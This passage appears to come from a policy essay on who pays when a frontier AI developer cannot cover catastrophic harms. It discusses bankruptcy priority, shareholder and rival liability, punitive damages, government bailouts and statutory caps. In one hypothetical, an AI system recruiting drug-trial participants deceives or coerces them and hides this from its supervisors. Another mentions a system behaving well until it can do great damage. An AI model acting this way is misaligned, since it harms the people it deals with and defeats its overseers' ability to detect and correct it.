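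Bebchuk and Fried (1996), in *The Uneasy Case for the Priority of Secured Claims in Bankruptcy*, took a milder position. They argued that a bank and a borrower often agree on collateral because it takes value from other creditors, and that partial priority for lenders deserved open-minded consideration as an alternative to full priority. Bebchuk and Fried (1997), replying to critics under the same main title, described several versions of partial priority. In one, a lender keeps its priority for only 75% of its secured claim. In another, it ranks ahead only of creditors who have explicitly agreed to this, and shares equally with everyone else. Neither version puts victims ahead of the lender.

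| Rule, applied to the same developer | Victims receive, cents per dollar | Victims' total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Present order | 17.6 | 52.9 |
| Lenders keep priority for 75% of their claim | 18.6 | 55.8 |
| Lenders share equally with all unsecured creditors | 21.4 | 64.1 |
| Victims rank behind lenders and case costs, ahead of everyone else | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| Victims rank next after case costs | 31.7 | 95.0 |

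Moving victims ahead of the compute suppliers helps them more than taking away the lenders' priority.

Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, found that paying victims before lenders can make the borrower less careful. Their example is a taxi owner who borrows $300 to buy a license, which keeps its value, and expects to earn another $200. An accident would do $1,000 of harm, and the owner can cut its probability from 20% to 10% through an effort as burdensome as losing $18. If the lender is paid first, the loan is safe and carries no interest. The owner then has $200 to lose in an accident, so the effort saves $20 on average and is worthwhile. If victims are paid first, the lender loses its money whenever there is an accident, so it demands about $333 back. The owner then has only $167 to lose, and because the effort would save only $16.70 on average, the owner doesn't make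 it.

In the same model, the present rules can be even worse. An owner who is free to borrow against everything can raise $500, spend the extra $200, and have nothing left to lose. Che and Spier therefore prefer a "Limited Seniority Rule", under which lenders rank ahead of victims only up to the amount the business needed for productive investment, and behind them for anything beyond that. Under this rule, victims of the developer in the table would receive 25 cents on the dollar if it had spent its $20 billion loan on chips, and 31.7 cents if it had already bought its chips and borrowed the money to pay dividends.

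Che and Spier's result depends on lenders only setting an interest rate. They acknowledge that the case for exposing a lender to loss is stronger if it can watch the borrower and impose conditions. Bebchuk and Fried expect lenders who could lose money to write stricter contracts and enforce them. A bank probably can't judge the safety of an AI model any better than an insurer can, but it could make outside testing a condition of the loan.

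Opponents also worry that companies would be unable to borrow. *The Easy Case for the Priority of Secured Claims in Bankruptcy* (Schwarcz 1997, a different Schwarcz from the critic of AI insurance) argued that collateral lets a struggling company borrow enough to recover, which also helps its unsecured creditors. After an AI disaster, a developer might need cash quickly to keep its staff and customers, but nobody would lend if $300 billion of claims ranked ahead of any new loan. The rule would therefore need an exception for rescue loans. Chapter 11 already has a similar one, which lets a court give a new lender first claim on the company's assets.

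AI developers could also avoid the rule quite easily. LoPucki expected companies to respond to tort priority by leasing their equipment instead of borrowing to buy it, since victims can't claim property that the company doesn't own. Anthropic already leases some of its chips. If the developer in the table had leased the chips that secured its loan, it would have $80 billion of assets, and victims with first priority would receive 25 cents on the dollar instead of 31.7. If its suppliers had also demanded $20 billion of deposits that they could keep after a default, victims would receive 18.3 cents, barely more than they do now.

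Bebchuk and Fried reply that courts look at what a contract does and would treat a lease that works like a loan as a loan. A true lease has a drawback, because the user has less reason to look after equipment that someone else will take back. Bebchuk and Fried also point out that their critics contradict themselves, since a rule that is easy to avoid can't do much damage to lending. For AI developers, easy avoidance seems the bigger problem, because they already rent most of their computing. A statute that only ranked victims ahead of banks would change little. To be useful, it would also have to rank victims ahead of claims under cloud and chip contracts, and cover deposits.

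Canada has a narrower form of priority. In 2019 its Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to two, that the trustee of Redwater Energy, a small bankrupt oil company in Alberta, had to use the company's assets to plug its old wells before paying its bank. The majority reasoned that the provincial regulator was enforcing a public duty, not collecting a debt as a creditor. A similar rule would help a regulator that ordered a bankrupt AI developer to secure its weights, but it would not help people already claiming damages, and the work would use up money that might have gone to them. Banks would also find it harder to plan for such a rule, because an AI developer has nothing comparable to the wells that an oil lender can count.

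### Making shareholders pay their share

Hansmann and Kraakman proposed in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that shareholders should cover whatever tort damages their company can't pay, in proportion to their holdings. Banks and suppliers would still have no claim on shareholders, because these creditors can negotiate for guarantees. Suppose a developer was worth $1.25 trillion before a disaster, owes victims $1 trillion, and can pay them only $400 billion. Someone who held $10,000 of its shares would lose that investment and owe another $4,800. A fund with 5% of the shares would owe $30 billion.

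The two law professors built on Shavell's argument about owners who can lose only part of what their company might owe. They cited a study that found unusually many small companies forming in hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980, apparently to avoid liability. They also noted that Shell planned to hire independent contractors to ship its crude oil after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. If shareholders were liable, the professors would rank tort victims lower in bankruptcy than the law does now, so their proposal is an alternative to LoPucki's.

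Shareholder liability might affect a developer's decisions long before a disaster. If investors thought there was a 1% chance each year of the $600 billion shortfall above, their expected loss would be $6 billion a year. They would have a strong reason to ask how thoroughly the company tested its models and to insist that it buy insurance.

Collecting from shareholders would be very hard because somebody would have to sue hundreds of thousands of them, many of whom would owe a few thousand dollars and could wait to see whether anyone came after them. Hansmann and Kraakman thought it would be enough to collect from most shareholders, including the largest, because institutions owned nearly half of all shares in big US companies. LoPucki replied that a mutual fund could change its records so that its customers owned the shares directly and owed the money themselves. The law protects pension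 savings from creditors even when the saver personally injured someone, so it would be odd to take those savings because the pension fund had owned shares in a company that injured someone.

Foreign investors would be even harder to reach. The law professor Joseph Grundfest noted that a German investor could set up a German company that held shares in one US company and nothing else. After a disaster the German company would be worthless, and US courts probably couldn't reach the investor. Such investors could pay more for the shares than Americans exposed to liability would, so the share price might barely change, which would remove the incentive to ask about safety. Hansmann and Kraakman suggested limiting how much of a company such thinly funded foreign holders could own. LoPucki thought this unworkable because officials would have to trace the original source of all the money invested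 in US companies.

Another problem is deciding which shareholders should pay, since shares change hands. Hansmann and Kraakman would charge whoever owned the shares when managers announced that some conduct would probably produce claims larger than the company's value. This rule might work tolerably well for an AI-caused blackout, though investors who understood the news first would sell to people who didn't before the announcement. It would work badly for a chatbot that harmed users over several years, since an early announcement would make the shareholders on that date pay for decisions that managers had not yet made.

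Investors in AI developers could also avoid liability by holding something other than shares. Anthropic raised a lot of money through convertible notes, whose holders would have owed nothing until the notes became stock. LoPucki notes that closing this gap would require making lenders liable too. Che and Spier doubt that liability for passive investors would improve safety, because such investors would demand a larger part of the company in return for the risk, leaving the founders with a smaller stake and less reason to be careful. Che and Spier are more favorable to liability for shareholders who can influence the company.

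That distinction fits AI developers well. Making everyone who bought Anthropic shares on Nasdaq pay for a disaster would create an enormous collection problem. Making SpaceX pay for a disaster caused by xAI, which it owns, would take one lawsuit against a rich defendant with the power to delay a release. Hansmann and Kraakman cite earlier writers, including Phillip Blumberg, who wanted to lift limited liability only within corporate groups, but they thought such reforms too modest. For AI, such a reform would catch the most important evasion, putting a dangerous model in a poorly funded subsidiary. It would not increase what victims of an independent company such as Anthropic could collect.

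### Making rival developers pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making the other leading developers pay what a failed one cannot. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the policyholders of a failed insurer. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its AI revenue. Bank regulators use a similar kind of formula to set banks' deposit insurance premiums.

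The Price-Anderson Act's pool for nuclear accidents also charges the whole industry, but it caps each operator's contribution. Friedman's outline would have the other developers cover the entire excess, giving them a large financial interest in each other's safety. In the $100 billion example, the developer declined the $4 billion of safeguards because they would save it only $1.5 billion. Under Friedman's outline, its rivals would face a 10% chance of paying the $70 billion it couldn't, and halving that risk would save them $3.5 billion. They could pay $2.5 billion of the safeguards' cost, enough to persuade the developer to adopt them, and still save $1 billion.

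Friedman doesn't specify such a payment but expects developers to find their own ways to reduce the shared risk. They might agree on common safety standards and audits, share tools for detecting dangerous behavior, or form a mutual insurer, as many large law firms have done. The statute could include an antitrust exemption for safety cooperation between competitors.

To press each other on safety, rivals would need access to inside information. A developer asked to prove that its next model was safe would worry about revealing how the model worked, and a lagging competitor could raise safety concerns just to delay a release. Nuclear operators put effective pressure on one another, but few of them compete for the same customers.

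The formula is also a poor measure of care. A developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same share after a rival's disaster, because its computing power, parameters and revenue would not change. A regulator could add audit results to the formula, but it would then have to judge safety itself, which Friedman hoped to leave mostly to the companies. A small open-weight developer might also score low on all three inputs despite publishing a dangerous model.

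The simplest rule is for the other companies to start paying only once the responsible developer has exhausted its own assets. This limits moral hazard because the developer would still lose everything it has. If the others took over after a fixed $10 billion instead, the safeguards in the example would save the developer only $0.5 billion, a third as much as before. But Friedman worries about forcing a company to fail if it is close to a safety breakthrough or if its assets might go to a less scrupulous buyer. If the others started paying before the developer's assets ran out, the developer could repay the money over time as a loan, or lose its government grants and legal safe harbors.

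Friedman thinks some moral hazard may even help, because a company that expects its rivals to become reckless has more reason to police them. That is optimistic, because it works only if the companies can stop each other.

The most serious danger is that one developer's failure could cause others to fail. Suppose a failed developer leaves $300 billion unpaid, four rivals divide it, and the others must cover any share that one of them cannot pay.

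| Rival | Share of the bill | First bill | Most it can pay | Final payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified group | 40% | 120 | 500 | 215 |
| Large specialist | 30% | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Smaller specialist | 20% | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Open-weight developer | 10% | 30 | 5 | 5 |

Victims would recover everything, but three more developers would go bankrupt, leaving only the largest. The real outcome could easily be worse, because the disaster would already have reduced the value of every AI company. Lenders would anticipate this and charge each developer for the risk created by its most careless competitor.

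State guaranty associations prevent such a chain of failures by capping what each insurer pays in a year, commonly at 1% or 2% of its premiums. If developers paid 2% of their revenue, Anthropic would have owed about $1.4 billion a year at its late-2026 revenue rate. It could afford that, but a $300 billion shortfall would take generations to clear at a similar pace. A legislature could set a higher cap, perhaps 10% or 20%, which would speed up payment but make further bankruptcies more likely.

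Liability could also extend to companies that helped supply the harmful product. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would classify frontier models as products and authorize joint and several liability along the AI value chain. A cloud company that sold access to a bankrupt developer's model might then owe most of a victim's damages. Holding that company liable is easier to defend than holding a competitor liable, because it would have profited from the model and could have refused to offer it. But victims would recover nothing extra under the bill if the developer had sold its model directly or published the weights for anyone to download.

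### Charging for near misses

A court can't make a developer pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or destroys the legal system. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer had been running an uninsurable risk, meaning a possible loss too large for private insurers to cover.

In Weil's example, an AI system recruits people for a trial of a risky drug. When honest recruitment fails, the system deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million.

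The rule would charge the developer while it still had money, for creating a danger even if no disaster followed. It might also apply to the break-in at Hugging Face. If a jury found that the failure in OpenAI's safeguards had carried a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, the additional damages would be $100 million, which OpenAI could easily pay.

Current US law would not allow most such awards. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution's due-process guarantee limits their size. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. The clinical-trial award would be 200 times the compensatory damages. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who aren't parties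 to the case, which would include nearly everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe. The best precedent for Weil is *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm.

Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. A statute would also warn developers in advance, which would address one of the Supreme Court's concerns, surprise punishment. But it couldn't override the constitutional limit. A legislature might do better to make the charge a civil penalty payable to the state. This would avoid giving a hundred plaintiffs $2 billion, but the penalty would face its own legal challenges.

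Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could estimate the risk. Different juries would reach very different figures, and developers might decide that investing in good lawyers was safer than investing in good safeguards. In the clinical-trial example, the extra damages would be $200 million if the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, and $20 billion if it put the chance at 2%. The larger award could bankrupt some developers, and the plaintiffs would probably collect none of it because punitive damages rank so low in a liquidation.

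Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of its size, even an unwritten one. A jury decides after a particular system has failed in a particular way, so it knows more than a regulator did before the release. This is a good answer to people who prefer regulation, but juries would still vary. Trout would prefer the government to cover the disaster itself in return for a fee on each training run, based on a survey of experts.

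In Weil's example, even a perfect estimate of the expected harm would produce too small an award unless every such deployment led to a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the average developer would pay $200 million for imposing $2 billion of expected harm. To make developers pay for all of that harm, the award would have to be $20 billion, or 2,000 times the actual damages. The rarer the near misses, the larger each award must be, and the harder it is to reconcile with due process or the developer's ability to pay.

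Large awards for small accidents could also encourage the wrong behavior. Che and Spier warn that inflated damages give owners more reason to move assets out of reach. A developer might invest in preventing or hiding the small failures that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the large ones. Weil acknowledges that the cheapest ways of avoiding minor harm may not reduce the catastrophic risk.

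An economic model by Chen and co-authors partly supports Weil. In the model, charging companies more than the actual harm for ordinary AI failures can stop them from giving their products too much autonomy, even if it slows their research. But for research aimed at reducing extreme risks, regulation can work better than any liability rule. Ramakrishnan (2026) goes further in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calling tort liability in some respects a perverse way to govern frontier AI. Ramakrishnan wants officials or neutral experts to have the power to investigate and reduce the risks in advance.

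The proposal fails for catastrophes that come without warning, which Weil (2024) names as a main weakness in *The limits of liability*. Someone who uses a model to make a pathogen might succeed the first time, and a system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would leave no earlier victims to sue. Incentives depend on what developers expect, so if they and their insurers are confident that no smaller accident will come first, the threat of punitive damages gives them almost no reason to prevent the large one.

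## Would the government end up paying?

If no smaller accident comes before a catastrophe, nobody will have made the developer pay in advance, and the victims will probably turn to the government. Governments have intervened after several disasters that could have bankrupted the companies involved. Some used taxes, and others made customers and shareholders pay. Some also limited what the company owed.

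### Airlines after September 11

After the hijackings of September 11, 2001, victims could argue that poor security had let the hijackers on board, which exposed American Airlines and United Airlines to claims far beyond their insurance. The U.S. *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (2001) became law eleven days after the attacks. It gave airlines $5 billion to cover their losses and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. Section 408 limited each airline's liability for the attacks, including punitive damages, to the amount of its insurance.

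Congress also created a fund for the injured and the families of the dead. An official called the special master set each award without considering whether an airline had been careless. The official had 120 days to decide a claim and another 20 to authorize payment. Awards covered financial loss and suffering, minus life insurance and similar payments. Anyone who applied gave up the right to sue for damages. The fund paid about $7 billion of taxpayers' money, and about 97% of the bereaved families took part. It paid nothing for damaged property, so building owners had to pursue the airlines' insurance.

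The fund made this a good deal for most victims, who would have fared very badly under the liability limit alone. In the earlier example, a developer with $100 billion of assets paid its victims about $53 billion in liquidation. If Congress had limited the developer's liability to its insurance, and it had carried $300 million, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2025, the victims would have collected only that amount and the shareholders would have kept most of the rest. A limit based on insurance also favors companies that bought very little insurance.

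Congress treated future attacks differently. For the next 180 days, the transportation secretary could cap an airline's liability to people on the ground at $100 million per attack, with the government responsible for anything above that. Congress later put this rule in the U.S. Code. It protects the airline just as well but lets victims keep their full claims for compensation.

### TEPCO after Fukushima

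Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable without limit, whether or not it was careless. The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi therefore left Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) with a bill that could have bankrupted it. In a bankruptcy, its bondholders would have been paid before people who had lost their homes, because Japanese law gave power companies' bonds a prior claim on the companies' assets.

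The government instead created a corporation that gives TEPCO money to pay the victims. By August 2026, TEPCO had asked for money 172 times and received about 11.6 trillion yen in grants, according to its *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). It had also received 189 billion yen under an indemnity contract with the state, bringing the total to about $75 billion at 155 yen to the dollar. TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025) shows that individuals received roughly a third of the compensation, and most of the rest went to businesses and decontamination.

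TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators repay the corporation over decades, largely from customers' electricity bills. Taxpayers cover the interest and bear the risk that the repayments fall short. The government also put 1 trillion yen into TEPCO in 2012 and took just over half of the voting shares. The old shareholders lost about 90% of their investment, but the banks and bondholders took no loss, so lenders have little reason to check a nuclear operator's safety before lending to it.

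Unlimited liability had not made TEPCO careful enough. In 2008 its calculations showed that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at the plant, but it had not raised its defenses by 2011. Managers may have doubted the estimate or balked at the cost, so this case can't show whether they were counting on a rescue.

### California's wildfire fund

California created its wildfire fund in July 2019, while PG&E was in bankruptcy over earlier fires. A utility that starts a fire pays roughly the first $1 billion of claims, and the fund reimburses it for the rest. The California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), which oversees the fund, puts the fund's original capacity at about $21 billion. Shareholders of the state's three large private utilities pay half, and the utilities' customers pay the other half through a surcharge of about $900 million a year, or roughly $78 per customer. The fund repaid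 a $2 billion start-up loan from the state by April 2023, so taxpayers have paid almost nothing.

Regulators later decide whether the utility acted prudently. If it didn't, its shareholders must reimburse the fund, but state law generally caps reimbursements over three years at a fifth of the equity invested in the utility's power lines. The cap doesn't apply if the utility consciously disregarded safety.

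The council thinks claims from the Eaton Fire, which Southern California Edison's power lines probably started in January 2025, could exhaust the original fund. If they do, customers and shareholders of the other two utilities will have paid for much of Edison's fire. Legislators created a second account of about $18 billion for later fires, but it held no money in June 2026. Risk & Insurance's *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund* (2026) reports that a state study recommended twice as much, and that even this amount would have only a 75% chance of lasting 20 years.

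An AI version would be harder to run because customers could avoid the surcharge by switching to a foreign or open-weight model. Fires also happen often enough for the state to estimate how much money it needs.

### Would a leading developer be allowed to fail?

Trout gives two conditions for what economists call charity hazard, the tendency to take less care because you expect help afterward. The disaster must be big enough to provoke an emergency response, and the industry must seem too important to lose. He thinks AI meets the first condition and increasingly meets the second, because administrations of both parties have treated it as critical to national security and the economy.

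OpenAI's executives have discussed the possibility. In November 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she expected a federal "backstop" for financing its data centers, as Gizmodo reported, and then retreated from the remark. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman said the government "ends up as the insurer of last resort" because AI will be so large, though he didn't want it writing OpenAI's insurance policies. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren wondered whether OpenAI was deliberately entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have to rescue it.

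The Trump administration ruled out a backstop for AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the United States had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place (Gill, *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*). But within weeks he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal would risk recession. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* quotes this remark as a sign of bailouts to come.

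Sacks's first argument is a good one against rescuing a single developer that has run out of money. The Pentagon signed contracts with four developers in 2025, so it would have alternatives. But the government would face much more pressure to act if a disaster set off an industry-wide bust. Promising no bailouts is also easier before a crisis than during one.

A government rescue can save the business, protect its owners or pay the victims, and it can do one without the others. In 2009 the US Treasury saved General Motors' business but let its old shareholders lose their investment. That is probably the best guide to what would happen to a developer whose own carelessness caused a disaster. If terrorists misused a model despite reasonable safeguards, the developer could present itself as another victim, as the airlines did after the September 11 attacks, and its owners might do much better.

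How much a rescue weakens the incentive to take care depends mainly on what happens to the owners. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and has a 10% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. As before, $4 billion of safeguards would halve that chance. The table shows how much the safeguards would save the owners, in billions of dollars, if they were sure of being treated like the owners of an earlier company.

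| Treatment after the disaster | Owners' loss | Expected saving from safeguards | Buys them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bankruptcy | 100 | 5 | Yes |
| General Motors: business saved, shareholders wiped out | 100 | 5 | Yes |
| TEPCO: shareholders lose 90% | 90 | 4.5 | Yes |
| California utility: repays up to a fifth | 20 | 1 to 2 | No |
| Airline: owes only its $300 million of insurance | 0.3 | 0.015 | No |

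If the owners thought there was more than a 20% chance that the government would pay everything and leave their stake alone, they would skip the safeguards. A developer worth only $30 billion would skip them even with no chance of a rescue. Expecting a rescue therefore weakens the incentives of the richest developers most, since they otherwise have the most to lose.

In practice, owners would lose something even with full government help, because customers might leave. Trout also points out that a public angry about a disaster may demand tougher regulation instead of a bailout, and to some extent the two exclude each other. Government help can also take indirect forms, such as emergency services, cheap loans or contracts.

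For the largest disasters, the government would pay something regardless of what happened to the company. Congress approved about $4.6 trillion of relief during the COVID-19 pandemic, mostly to replace lost income and support businesses and public services. That was less than a third of the pandemic's estimated $16 trillion cost.

### Charging developers for a government guarantee

If the government will end up paying anyway, it could charge for the risk beforehand. In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes compulsory government indemnity, in which the government agrees to cover future claims against a developer in return for a fee. Developers would have to pay for each training run that uses more than a set amount of effective computing power, which is the number of calculations adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are.

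A government agency would estimate the cost of various disasters, and a yearly survey of experts would estimate their probability. If the experts put the chance that a model of a certain size would cause a $16 trillion pandemic at 0.01%, the fee for that risk would be $1.6 billion, about nine days of Anthropic's revenue in late 2026. If they put the chance at 1%, the fee would be $160 billion and almost nobody would train the model.

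Nobody can check the experts' answers against a disaster that hasn't happened, so Trout would reward them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert picks an answer and also predicts how many other experts will pick each one. An answer earns a good score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. In the standard version, an expert who picks answer *k* scores

ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ)

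where *x*ₖ is the share of experts who picked it and *y*ₖ is the (geometric) average of the predicted shares. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 35% of experts say the risk is above 1%, but the experts had predicted, on average, that only 20% would. The 35% each score ln(0.35/0.20), or about +0.56. The other 65% each score ln(0.65/0.80), or about −0.21, since the predicted share for their answer was 80%.

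This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will expect that view to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. So they should expect the honest answer to score well, provided they think most others are answering honestly too.

Developers would take part in the survey because they know things outsiders don't, but they also want low fees. Trout's main solution is to ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Developers could still agree to understate the risk, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees. Trout would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and make sure most respondents were independent. Nobody could be allowed to poll the experts just before the survey, because the method depends on respondents not knowing what others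 will say.

The fees would help pay for safety research through quadratic financing, which favors projects with many backers. To find a project's total funding, you add up the square roots of the contributions and square the result. If one developer gives a project $100 million, the project gets $100 million and the government adds nothing. If four developers give $25 million each, it gets $400 million, of which the government pays $300 million. The government's contribution offsets each developer's incentive to let others fund research that everyone can use.

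The proposal's main strength is that developers pay before anything goes wrong. It could discourage them from risking even a disaster that would leave no courts or companies behind, which no rule about damages can do. It also replaces many juries' guesses with one published number.

The main weakness of Trout's proposal is that the fee may not reflect how careful a developer is. Trout criticizes the old fees for nuclear indemnity because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run it safely. But he recommends basing the AI fee on effective computing power, which has much the same problem. Two developers training models of equal size could pay the same fee even if only one tested its model properly. Developers would then save nothing by installing safeguards, as happens when an insurer can't check them. Asking the surveyed experts about each developer's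 safeguards would help, but they would need access to the companies' internal information.

The survey could also produce a wrong answer even if the experts are honest, because rewarding candor won't correct a mistaken belief that most of them share. Trout acknowledges that researchers need to test both mechanisms further. If the government spends the fees on research instead of saving them for victims, taxpayers would still have to pay after a disaster. Trout notes that the scheme is in effect a tax on risk, and he wants it to include an expiry date or a way of handing more of the risk back to companies over time.

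### Limiting liability by statute

A government could also limit what developers owe and leave the victims to bear the loss. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which OpenAI endorsed in 2026, would free a developer from liability for a "critical harm" unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, the developer would have to publish a safety plan and follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on the model's risks. It could also qualify by accepting certain EU rules or letting a federal agency test its models.

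The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing or used more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The harm had to meet the threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. It also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system acting without meaningful human control in a way that would be criminal for a person. The shield would therefore not have covered a human-directed cyberattack on a power grid.

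Under the bill's threshold, a careless developer might have owed close to $1 billion to the families of 99 people killed by an engineered pathogen, but nothing if the pathogen had killed 100. The bill also had no compensation fund, so victims would have received less than they would from a bankrupt company.

OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Supporters of liability limits can also argue that open-ended liability scares off investors, and that damages beyond a company's worth don't make it more careful. The second argument justifies a cap close to what the company is worth, but not a cap of zero.

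Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and backed another that required public safety plans and made developers liable for serious harm to children. Anat Lior, a Drexel University law professor quoted by Munis, pointed out that the law often holds companies that do very dangerous things liable regardless of fault, whereas this bill required proof of intent or recklessness. Weil told Munis the bill offered near-total protection in return for a weak requirement. That seems right, because each developer would write its own safety plan. The Secure AI project, a campaign group, said its poll found that 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The question, as the group described it, was likely to get that answer, since few people favor exempting any company from liability.

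The bill never left committee. It missed several deadlines and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) record. In July the governor signed a different bill, Senate Bill 315, which resembles the safety rules in New York and California. Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* notes that the law doesn't give individuals a right to sue.

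Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. The closest proposal is the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025. It would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over mistakes made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the developers' systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems. It wasn't written for catastrophes. Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee by September 2026, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

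Federal law could also limit liability less directly, by overriding state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to do this for three years. Senate negotiators also wanted to override state AI laws, in exchange for a federal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Most tort claims rest on state law, so victims might have nobody to sue if Congress overrode state negligence law as well as state AI statutes and let only the government enforce the new federal duty. Other Democrats want to make it easier to sue developers, and Law360's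 *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports a House draft that would do so.

### The EU's rule on insolvent companies

The European Union has moved toward more liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member countries must write into national law, applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The old directive let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items at €70 million or more, but the new one does not.

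If victims can't get compensation because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, the directive also allows a country to use an existing compensation scheme or create a new one, preferably without public money. It doesn't require countries to do either. A scheme funded by industry would face the same problems as California's fund, with far less information about how much money it needs.

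The rules on who else can be liable will probably help European victims more. If a US developer went bankrupt, victims might be able to claim in full from the company that imported its system into the EU or from a manufacturer that built the model into its own product. A large carmaker or software company could pay far more than a bankrupt start-up. But the importer might be a local subsidiary of the developer with few assets of its own.

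Only people can claim under the directive, so a hospital or bank could not use it to recover its own losses. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which would include some open-weight models. A company that built such a model into a product it sold could still be liable for that product, but someone harmed by a criminal using a downloaded copy would have no such company to sue.
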